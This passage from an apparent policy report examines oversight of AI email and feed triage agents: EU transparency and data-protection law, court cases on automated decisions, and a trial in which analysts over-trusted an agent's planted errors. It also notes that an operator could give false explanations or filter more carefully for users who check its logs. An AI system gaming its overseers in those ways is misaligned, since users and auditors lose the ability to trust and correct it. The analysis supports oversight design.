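| The same, minus posts that software rates as low quality | The platform's quality rating | 0, 1 or 2 |
| The most-watched posts in the country | Other users | 0 |
| A staff selection | The platform's editors | Almost certainly 0 |

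EDRi suggests that YouTube could fill its home page with a curated selection of popular videos or with the videos other users watch most. Both options would be better than a blank page for someone who wants something to watch, but they would not help a small sender whose posts the profiled feed had ranked too low to be seen.

The published parameters are most likely to reveal a change to a feed when its criteria change. Terms and conditions are public, so a researcher could save them every month and compare the versions. When X began to favour posts from people who follow each other, it had to list that criterion in its terms if it was among the most significant, although X is the first to judge whether it was. A platform that changes only the weights, as TikTok may have done between the two rounds of experiments on its feed, could leave its terms unchanged.

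Systematic bias is harder to find this way. Comparing the profiled feed with a chronological one can reveal it, unless it comes from a quality rating that the platform applies to both. Article 27 requires the platform to disclose the rating if it is a main parameter, but users can't tell whose posts the rating pushes down from a statement like "we reduce low-quality content".

Neither article would reveal that an operator had suppressed a single item. A rule that hides one news story about the operator affects too few posts to count as a main parameter, and the operator could also apply it to the chronological feed without profiling users. Under Article 40(3), the Commission or the national regulator can order one of the largest services to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems. An honest and thorough answer might reveal such a rule, but the regulator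 would first need a reason to ask.

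## Automated decisions and the right to an explanation under data protection law

Under the GDPR, individuals can ask a company for their own data without giving a reason, whereas a regulator needs a reason to investigate a filter. The right of access covers email as well as public feeds, because the GDPR applies to nearly any company that handles personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

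Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their data. If Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. A resident can therefore ask for the data behind even a trivial discard, but is only sure of an explanation if the discard was significant.

### When a score counts as a decision

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

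The court held that the credit score itself is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not get an explanation from anyone, because the credit agency would not owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't have the details.

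Many triage agents also use one program to score items and another to act on the scores. Suppose an employer's agent archives every job application that a recruitment company's program scores below 40. After SCHUFA, the recruitment company can't avoid responsibility by saying it only supplied a score.

A personal inbox is harder to classify. The mark is only a hint if the user often opens messages marked as unimportant, but it almost entirely determines what they read if they have stopped checking, as Siegler did after a few months. Whether a ranking counts as a decision could depend on the user's habits, which would be an awkward basis for a legal duty.

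### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. When she asked why, the agency sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and cited trade secrets as its reason for not saying more.

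The court held that she could demand a concise, plain explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the software used. The court suggested that, for profiling like this, it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The worked answer about the water notice does this by telling the resident that the agent would have shown the notice if the resident had opened the last three circulars.

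An operator that gives a plausible reason instead of the real one therefore breaks the law, but the customer may have no way to find out. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to hand over the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could test its explanation. The CJEU did not require this. The phone company's refusal plainly contradicted her good rating, but a resident whose agent gives a false reason for archiving a message usually has no such outside evidence.

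The CJEU also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. An Austrian law generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

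### Danny Mekić against X

The court case most similar to a triage agent discarding something concerns a hidden demotion on X. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, shared a news article about criticism of EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's software, which looks for certain words, flagged the post and hid his account and posts from search. This required no profile of Mekić. The law firm Covington notes in *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) that automated decisions don't always involve profiling.

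X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he found out from other users who had searched for him and couldn't find him. After five days X reviewed the post, concluded that the restriction was wrong and lifted it, again without telling him. When he asked for his data under Article 15, X referred him to its privacy policy. X identified the post that had triggered the restriction only three months after his request, when the case was already in court.

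On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Article 22 applied (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X had argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the software's parameters. The court held that a human must take part in the decision itself, with the authority to change it and access to all the relevant data. By that standard, if a user glances at ten of the day's discards, the rest are still automated decisions.

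The court also found the effect significant. Mekić used the account to present himself professionally, so losing reach affected his work. Being associated with child abuse could also have had serious consequences, such as trouble entering the United States if X had reported him there, though the court found no proof that X had done so.

The court said X should have told Mekić about the restriction when it imposed it. It ordered X to explain the factors behind the decision and to hand over his reputation scores, his labels and his entries in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. X would owe €4,000 for each day of delay after the first month. But the court rejected his request about an alleged blacklist because nothing showed that he was on one, and said that he had no right to X's algorithm. A day later the same court ruled that X had also broken the Digital Services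 Act, partly by hiding his account without telling him, as Golunova (2024) reports in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*.

X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and appealed. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes itself and rejected most of X's secrecy claims, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X had argued, for example, that revealing its spam labels would help people get around the filter. The court noted that there were only a few labels, some outdated, and that X had shown no concrete risk. It let X withhold employees' names and give only the date of each automated action, not the exact time, since knowing how fast the systems react could help people who run bots.

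The ruling, which concerned a restriction that had lasted five days, came two and a half years after Mekić's request and took effect immediately. Van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* that the ruling applied existing law without reinterpreting it, and that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

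### Is hiding one item a significant effect?

The Amsterdam court relied on guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, a decision is significant if it could considerably affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a long-lasting or permanent effect, or, at the extreme, exclude people or discriminate against them.

Discarding an ordinary email will rarely meet this test. Most residents who miss the water notice will cope without water on Thursday morning. For a neighbour who uses a dialysis machine at home, the same discard could be dangerous, although the notice contains nothing that would let the filter detect this. That neighbour could argue that the guidelines cover a decision's potential effects, and that a filter which hides such notices without information about who depends on them could do serious harm. The operator could reply that,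 on this reading, every spam filter in Europe makes thousands of significant decisions a day, and that the ban would make email unworkable. A court would probably side with the operator on routine mail, and look more closely at an agent that archives letters from hospitals.

A job offer is a stronger case, because the user may lose the job if an agent archives an offer that expires on Friday. The operator could argue that the message remained searchable and that the employer set the deadline. This argument is weaker after SCHUFA, under which an early step can count as the decision when it largely determines the outcome. Leaving one job advert out of a feed of 200 matters much less, but hiding all managerial jobs from women would be discrimination.

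The Dun & Bradstreet case is weak evidence that the threshold for a significant effect isn't very high. The refused phone contract would have cost only €10 a month, but the CJEU was deciding what an explanation must contain and did not examine whether the refusal was significant.

Hiding one news story would almost never affect a reader significantly, since most readers will hear the news elsewhere, but hiding every story about one party in the months before an election might. When the politician Tom Vandendriessche sued Meta, a Belgian court similarly found that removing several of his posts did not affect him significantly but that shadow banning him did, because it greatly reduced his reach (BDK Advokati, *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*).

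On that reasoning, Article 22 covers a systematic bias in what an agent discards more readily than the suppression of a single item. This fits the news example but works badly for email, where one hidden fraud alert can harm the user more than a year of missing newsletters.

### The recipient's claim and the sender's

Mekić sued as the author of the hidden posts. The people who couldn't find him would have had a much weaker case, because being unable to find one account for five days changes little in their lives. With email, either the sender or the recipient can have more at stake. When an employer's agent discards an application, the applicant loses a chance of a job, while the employer loses one candidate among many. When a personal agent discards an insurer's final reminder, the recipient may lose their cover, while the insurer loses one customer.

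The GDPR protects only individuals, so the housing cooperative has no claim of its own when a filter hides its notice. A volunteer who writes under their own name could ask the operator what data it holds about them, including any score it gives them as a sender.

Individual senders are in one respect better protected than recipients. A resident who switches on an agent can consent to its decisions or accept them as part of a contract, but a stranger who writes to the resident has usually done neither. If discarding the message significantly affects the stranger, the operator needs either a law that authorises the discard or a human who takes part in the decision. This could seriously constrain the use of agents to screen job applications.

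Senders' requests can also put recipients at risk. A harasser could ask an operator whether a former partner's agent archives the harasser's messages. Under Article 15, the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so the operator should be able to refuse.

### Who has to answer

The GDPR places these duties on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use the data. A company that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor and doesn't have to answer access requests itself. The regulation exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. Under its recitals, companies that supply the means for such activities are still covered, but this doesn't make a processor a controller.

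| Arrangement | Who probably has to answer |
|---|---|
| Gmail's own ranking | Google, which designs and runs it |
| A hosted assistant that follows the user's instructions | The provider, if it decides what counts as important; otherwise possibly nobody |
| A model on the user's own computer | Nobody |
| An employer's agent that sorts applications | The employer, and perhaps the company that supplies the scores |

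Hosted assistants are the difficult case. If a user tells one to "archive anything that isn't important", the provider could say that it merely carried out the instruction, and the user could invoke the household exemption. A sender would then have nobody to ask for an explanation, and the user would have only a processor that doesn't owe them one. But the user doesn't know how the model defines "important". The provider chose or trained the model, so it made most of the decision and should probably count as a controller. SCHUFA supports this view by analogy, because the CJEU wanted to avoid a result in which the only party that owes an explanation can't give it. The answer is less clear if the instruction is exact, such as "archive everything from this address".

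The EU Court of Justice has recently given companies more responsibility under the GDPR. Its Russmedia ruling of December 2025 put the GDPR ahead of the rules that shield platforms from liability for what their users post. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, warns that this could lead platforms to remove far more lawful speech. Making email providers answer for every message could likewise give them a reason to discard more messages.

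### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025). The proposal would replace the article's ban with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. A mail provider could then argue more easily that its contract with a user covers automated triage, though this wouldn't help it with senders who have no contract with it.

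AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the change would abandon the general ban, and EDRi (2026) made a similar criticism. The member states seem to have agreed. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, their first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026, left Article 22 unchanged.

The rest of the package then stalled. EU leaders had called for agreement on it before the end of 2026, according to a Council of the EU progress report. Around the middle of the year, however, the member states' ambassadors took a planned vote on the Council's text off their agenda and left the file to the incoming Irish presidency, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. By then, two European Parliament committees had adopted a draft report. The current Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a change.

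### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. People can ask an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions a human makes with the help of AI, so it would apply when a recruiter reads an AI-ranked list and rejects the people at the bottom.

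The EU AI Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk, but not assistants that sort personal email. Article 86 also places no duties on people who use AI for private purposes. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mostly fills gaps left by the GDPR.

### What a successful request would yield

A resident who wins such a case against an email operator could expect a faithful copy of the data on their account, including any importance scores, labels and logs of automated actions, with the date of each. For a significant discard, they could also expect a short account of the factors that mattered in the decision. They would not get the model or the names of staff.

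The copy would be more useful than the explanation for finding a pattern. In the running example, small local organisations sent 280 of the 3,500 messages that weren't spam, and 80 of those 280 reached the inbox. Grouping the log by sender would show that the agent discarded 71% of their mail, compared with 56% of other non-spam mail. Explanations of single discards would not reveal this, because "you have never written to this sender" sounds reasonable each time.

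Many users could make the same request and pool the results. X pointed out that Mekić was a journalist writing a doctoral thesis on automated decisions and might publish articles about X's systems. The court found that he had not abused the right of access, since he was entitled to check his data whatever else he did with it. Researchers could probably organise such requests, as long as the participants also want to check their own data.

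A complete log could also expose targeted suppression. Users can request a copy without suspecting anything, so someone who did so once a year might find three archived alerts from their bank, though the money would probably be gone by then.

Earlier warning would require operators to tell people about a significant decision when making it, as the Amsterdam court said X should have done. This would work for penalties, because X knew that it was restricting an account. It would work badly for triage mistakes, because an agent that archives a job offer by mistake has classified the offer as unimportant and so would not send a notice.

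Article 15 also covers only records that exist. X had to hand over the Guano notes because it had kept them. An operator that deletes its record of discards after a day can truthfully answer that it has nothing to copy, and can defend the deletion by citing the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary.

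## Whether people use inspection tools

A yearly data request can reveal a hidden bank alert only if the user sends it and reads the answer. Discard logs, random samples and feeds without profiling also help only if people use them. In surveys, many people say they want more control over filtering, but platforms' own figures show that few use the controls they have.

### What people say

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US in late 2022. When asked how they wanted their social media feeds chosen, 37.8% preferred recommendations based on what they had watched or read, 18.1% preferred recommendations based on similar users, and 19.4% wanted no personalisation. The other 24.7% didn't know. The researchers described the feed without personalisation as content "presented randomly", so a chronological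 feed might have attracted more people. However, they measured only intentions, and warn that people might not give up convenient recommendations when they face the choice.

Support looks much stronger in a YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland in spring 2024. According to People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling by default and 9% were opposed. Campaign groups commissioned the poll, and its wording probably raised support. It offered feeds based on what "users themselves decide they want to see", and its definition of profiling included the claim that platforms use it to keep people online longer. Supporting a different default for everyone also takes less effort than changing one's own settings.

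### What people do

There seems to be no public figure for how many people in the EU have switched to a feed without profiling, though the European Commission has sought research on it. *Measuring Risk 2* (2026), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports that Snap tells EU regulators its users can disable personalised recommendations. But the institute's press release, *New KGI Report Finds US Litigation Reveals Gaps*, says neither Snap nor YouTube publishes the usage data needed to judge whether its safety measures work.

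Better figures exist for other controls, mostly because of US lawsuits over harm to minors. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) collected them in *Measuring Risk* from court documents and EU risk assessments. The keyword figure below divides the 2.6 million EU users who had filtered words or hashtags on TikTok by the 170 million European users that Social Media Today reports.

| Control | How it starts | Share of users |
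|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily screen-time reminder | On by default | 77–91% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | User switches it on | about 1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders | User switches it on | 0.7–1.8% |
| TikTok keyword filters in the EU | User enters words | about 1.5% |
| Instagram break reminders, teenagers | User switches it on | 0.4% |
| Instagram "Not Interested" button | User taps it | 0.029% |

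Before launching its optional break reminders, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use them. In a separate survey of Instagram users in nine countries, 38% felt they had spent more time on the app than they wanted.

Most of these figures come from the plaintiffs' filings and expert reports, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. Break reminders also serve a different purpose from a discard log, and adults might manage their mailboxes more carefully than teenagers manage their screen time. Still, probably no more than a few per cent of users would open a log that they have to find for themselves.

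### Why so few people use the controls

Some controls are hard to find. One expert counted seven steps to change TikTok's screen-time settings, and only 37% of users knew the tools existed. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta had put its feed without profiling behind a logo, and that users who chose that feed lost direct access to their messages. Their choice was also reset whenever they reopened the app, until a Dutch court ordered Meta to save it.

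Other controls bring little visible benefit. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommendation systems, participants were less likely to open the page with posts from accounts they followed, because the main feed already included such posts. Some preferred to steer the feed through behaviour such as deliberately watching a video to the end. Low use of buttons therefore understates how much people try to control a feed, although they can steer it this way only by responding to items they can see.

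If 1% of an agent's discards are wanted messages (the elusion rate), a mailbox owner who checks ten random discards a day will find nothing on about nine days out of ten. If the agent improves and the rate falls to 0.2%, they will find a wanted message about once every 50 days. Checking becomes less rewarding as the agent improves, though a missed job offer does as much harm as before.

Inspection tools also ask for some of the attention that people adopted a triage agent to save.

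### The phishing trial

People who do check may agree with the agent too quickly. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft. The 167 participants were outside security analysts, and each had to classify 25 emails as malicious or not.

One group of 52 analysts got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious at the top. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order as the second group, but without the verdicts or any sign that an AI had sorted them.

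The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails Bono used for the queues, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. The agent had supposedly cleared one malicious email, with a believable explanation, and flagged one harmless email. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and a malicious email was worth four times as many points as a harmless one.

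| What analysts did | Saw the agent's verdicts | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Accepted a harmless email that the agent had rightly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Condemned a harmless email that the agent had wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails and didn't simply accept its warnings. They were much more willing to accept its assurances that an email was safe.

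The verdicts seem to have made analysts less suspicious rather than less able to tell malicious emails from harmless ones. Without AI, analysts judged 83% of the wrongly cleared emails malicious, but also 35% of the harmless ones. With the verdicts, those rates were 54% and 14%. The groups scored about the same on d′, a standard measure of how well people tell two categories apart, with 1.3 without AI and 1.2 with it. The order of the emails may also have affected the results, because analysts who saw the verdicts always got the wrongly cleared email after the flagged ones. Bono doesn't report these rates for the group that had the same order without the verdicts, which could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts.

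Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing cleared emails and that the product should keep hiding them. On the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, hiding cleared emails let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, which is a good argument for a busy security team. But when the agent wrongly called dangerous emails safe, analysts who saw that assessment still caught 54% of them. They would catch none if the product hid those emails.

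For a personal inbox, the trial supports showing discarded messages without the agent's verdict. If users overlooked wanted messages at the trial's rates, they would find about 1.6 of the three in a monthly sample with verdicts shown, and about 2.5 without. The gap may be smaller in practice, because people probably recognise mail they want more easily than a disguised fraud.

### Checking declines as agents succeed

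In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, several participants checked later tasks more carefully after experiencing or hearing about a failure. They checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, or the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. The study compares this with automation complacency, the long-established finding that people monitor a system less when it performs reliably.

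According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Checking would probably decline further with email, because users rarely see the agent's mistakes. A programmer whose agent makes a mistake may see the program crash and start checking again.

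### What each mechanism costs in minutes

In the running example, the agent discards 1,050 messages a week, including 10.5 that the user wanted. The estimates below assume that judging a message from its subject line takes five seconds, and they spread set-up time over a year. The other times are guesses.

| Mechanism | Assumption | Minutes a week | Wanted messages recovered a week |
|---|---|---|---|
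| Reading the whole discard log | 1,050 entries | 88 | 10.5 |
| Skimming the log by sender | 150 senders, 2 seconds each | 5 | Depends on the senders |
| Random sample | 10 messages a day | 6 | 0.7 |
| Notice to known senders | Senders read about 93 notices | 0 | 1.9 |
| Asking why a message is missing | 2 questions, 1 minute each | 2 | 0, as the user already knows of it |
| Allow-list of 20 senders | 15 minutes at first, then 5 a month | 1.4 | 1.4 |
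| Script comparing the inbox with all mail | 1 hour at first, then 5 minutes a month | 2.3 | 0, but it shows patterns |
| Second agent | 238 extra messages a month | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Yearly data request | 2.5 hours a year | 2.9 | 0, usually too late |
| Outside audit | 10-minute summary once a year | 0.2 | 0 |

At the same reading speed, the agent saves the user 88 minutes a week. Using every inspection tool except the full log would take about 24 of those minutes, more than a quarter, so few people would do it.

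The second agent recovers the most messages per minute of the user's time, unless its mistakes overlap with the first agent's as in the earlier example. That overlap would cut the 8.9 to 3.5.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumed five seconds per item. Bono's analysts averaged 50 to 57 seconds per email, although they had to open files and look for fraud. At that speed, reviewing the random sample would take about an hour a week.

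### Defaults, lasting choices and unrequested samples

TikTok's default reminder reached at least 50 times as many users as the breaks that users had to switch on. But a tool that reaches many people may still do little to help them. In TikTok's tests, its screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, and its leadership would accept a fall of no more than 5%. In another internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos encouraging them to take a break.

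The best defaults for a triage agent therefore work without the user's attention, such as a log kept by the server and a ban on deleting messages. The allow-list could also start with everyone the user has written to, which would protect users who never open the settings.

Choices should also persist. If people have to choose a feed each time they open the app, at five seconds a time and ten times a day, they spend almost six minutes a week on it, as long as checking the random sample takes. Choosing once takes a few seconds, though Fabbri points out that it is still an open question whether many people will use a lasting choice.

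An agent can also show users a few discarded items without being asked, which some people would welcome. In *PILOT* (2025), a study of controls for social media feeds, one participant wanted "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me", and another wanted uncurated posts mixed in. *Compass* (2026) tested a system that sends notifications in the feed about how posts match users' preferences. Its eight participants gave useful feedback on 33.7% of the matches the system was uncertain about, but on only 9.0% of those it was confident about.

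An agent that asked only about uncertain cases would get more answers, but it would miss the same errors as sampling near the cut-off. Random samples avoid this problem, but fewer people may respond. If a user answered 9% of the questions about 300 random discards, the agent would have 27 answers. Even if all 27 were "not wanted", the true elusion rate could be as high as 10.5%, or more than 400 lost messages a month. The agent must not count silence as "not wanted", because it would then look more accurate the less its user responded.

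### Letting others check

Pooling samples divides the work among users. Suppose 1,000 members of a consumer group use the same agent, and each spends 50 seconds a week checking ten random discards. If their mailboxes resemble the running example, about 440 of the 10,000 messages come from small local organisations, enough to reveal a bias against these senders that no member could have found alone in the same time.

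Professional auditors need even less from users, but they may check the wrong thing. Solarova and colleagues found that the first audits under the Digital Services Act overlooked how people experience the controls over recommendations. An auditor could report how many users opened a control in the past year, how many changed something, and how many of those changes were still in place a month later. Chapman and Steinberg show that platforms already collect similar data for their own use.

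A group can also act on what it finds. Bits of Freedom's lawsuit changed Meta's apps even for Dutch users who had never looked for the feed without profiling, because Meta could make the same change for everyone.

### Are a few active users enough?

Defenders of optional tools can reply that even if most people ignore them, a few active users will find the problems and the operator will fix them for everyone. Whether this works depends largely on how many people lose the same message. If one user in 1,000 checks ten of their 150 daily discards at random, a message wrongly discarded for all of its 15,000 intended recipients will be checked by one of them on average.

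| Discarded message | Recipients | Chance that an active user finds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter blocked by a shared spam filter | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Housing cooperative's water notice | 300 | 2% |
| Fraud alert to one bank customer | 1 | 0.007% |

For the newsletter, the reply holds even if active users are as rare as people who tap Instagram's "Not Interested" button, since the chance is still about 86%. Someone must also collect the reports, and the operator must be willing to fix the filter. An operator that hid the newsletter on purpose would need outside pressure.

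Inspection by a few active users doesn't protect everyone else when each person has their own agent. If 300 residents' agents each archive a water notice because of what that resident has opened before, correcting one agent doesn't correct the other 299. Nor does it protect the victim of targeted suppression, unless the victim is one of the active users.

Systematic lean falls in between. Active users can expose it if they receive the kind of mail the filter disfavours, but they may not be typical of all users. In the six-country survey, people who would choose a feed without personalisation were more aware of algorithms, more worried about privacy and slightly older than others. A filter could bury newsletters in a minority language unnoticed if few of the people who check discards read that language.

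An operator can also see who opens the log, and could filter those users' mail more carefully than everyone else's. To prevent this, the mail server could invite randomly chosen users to check a sample of the day's decisions after the agent has made them.
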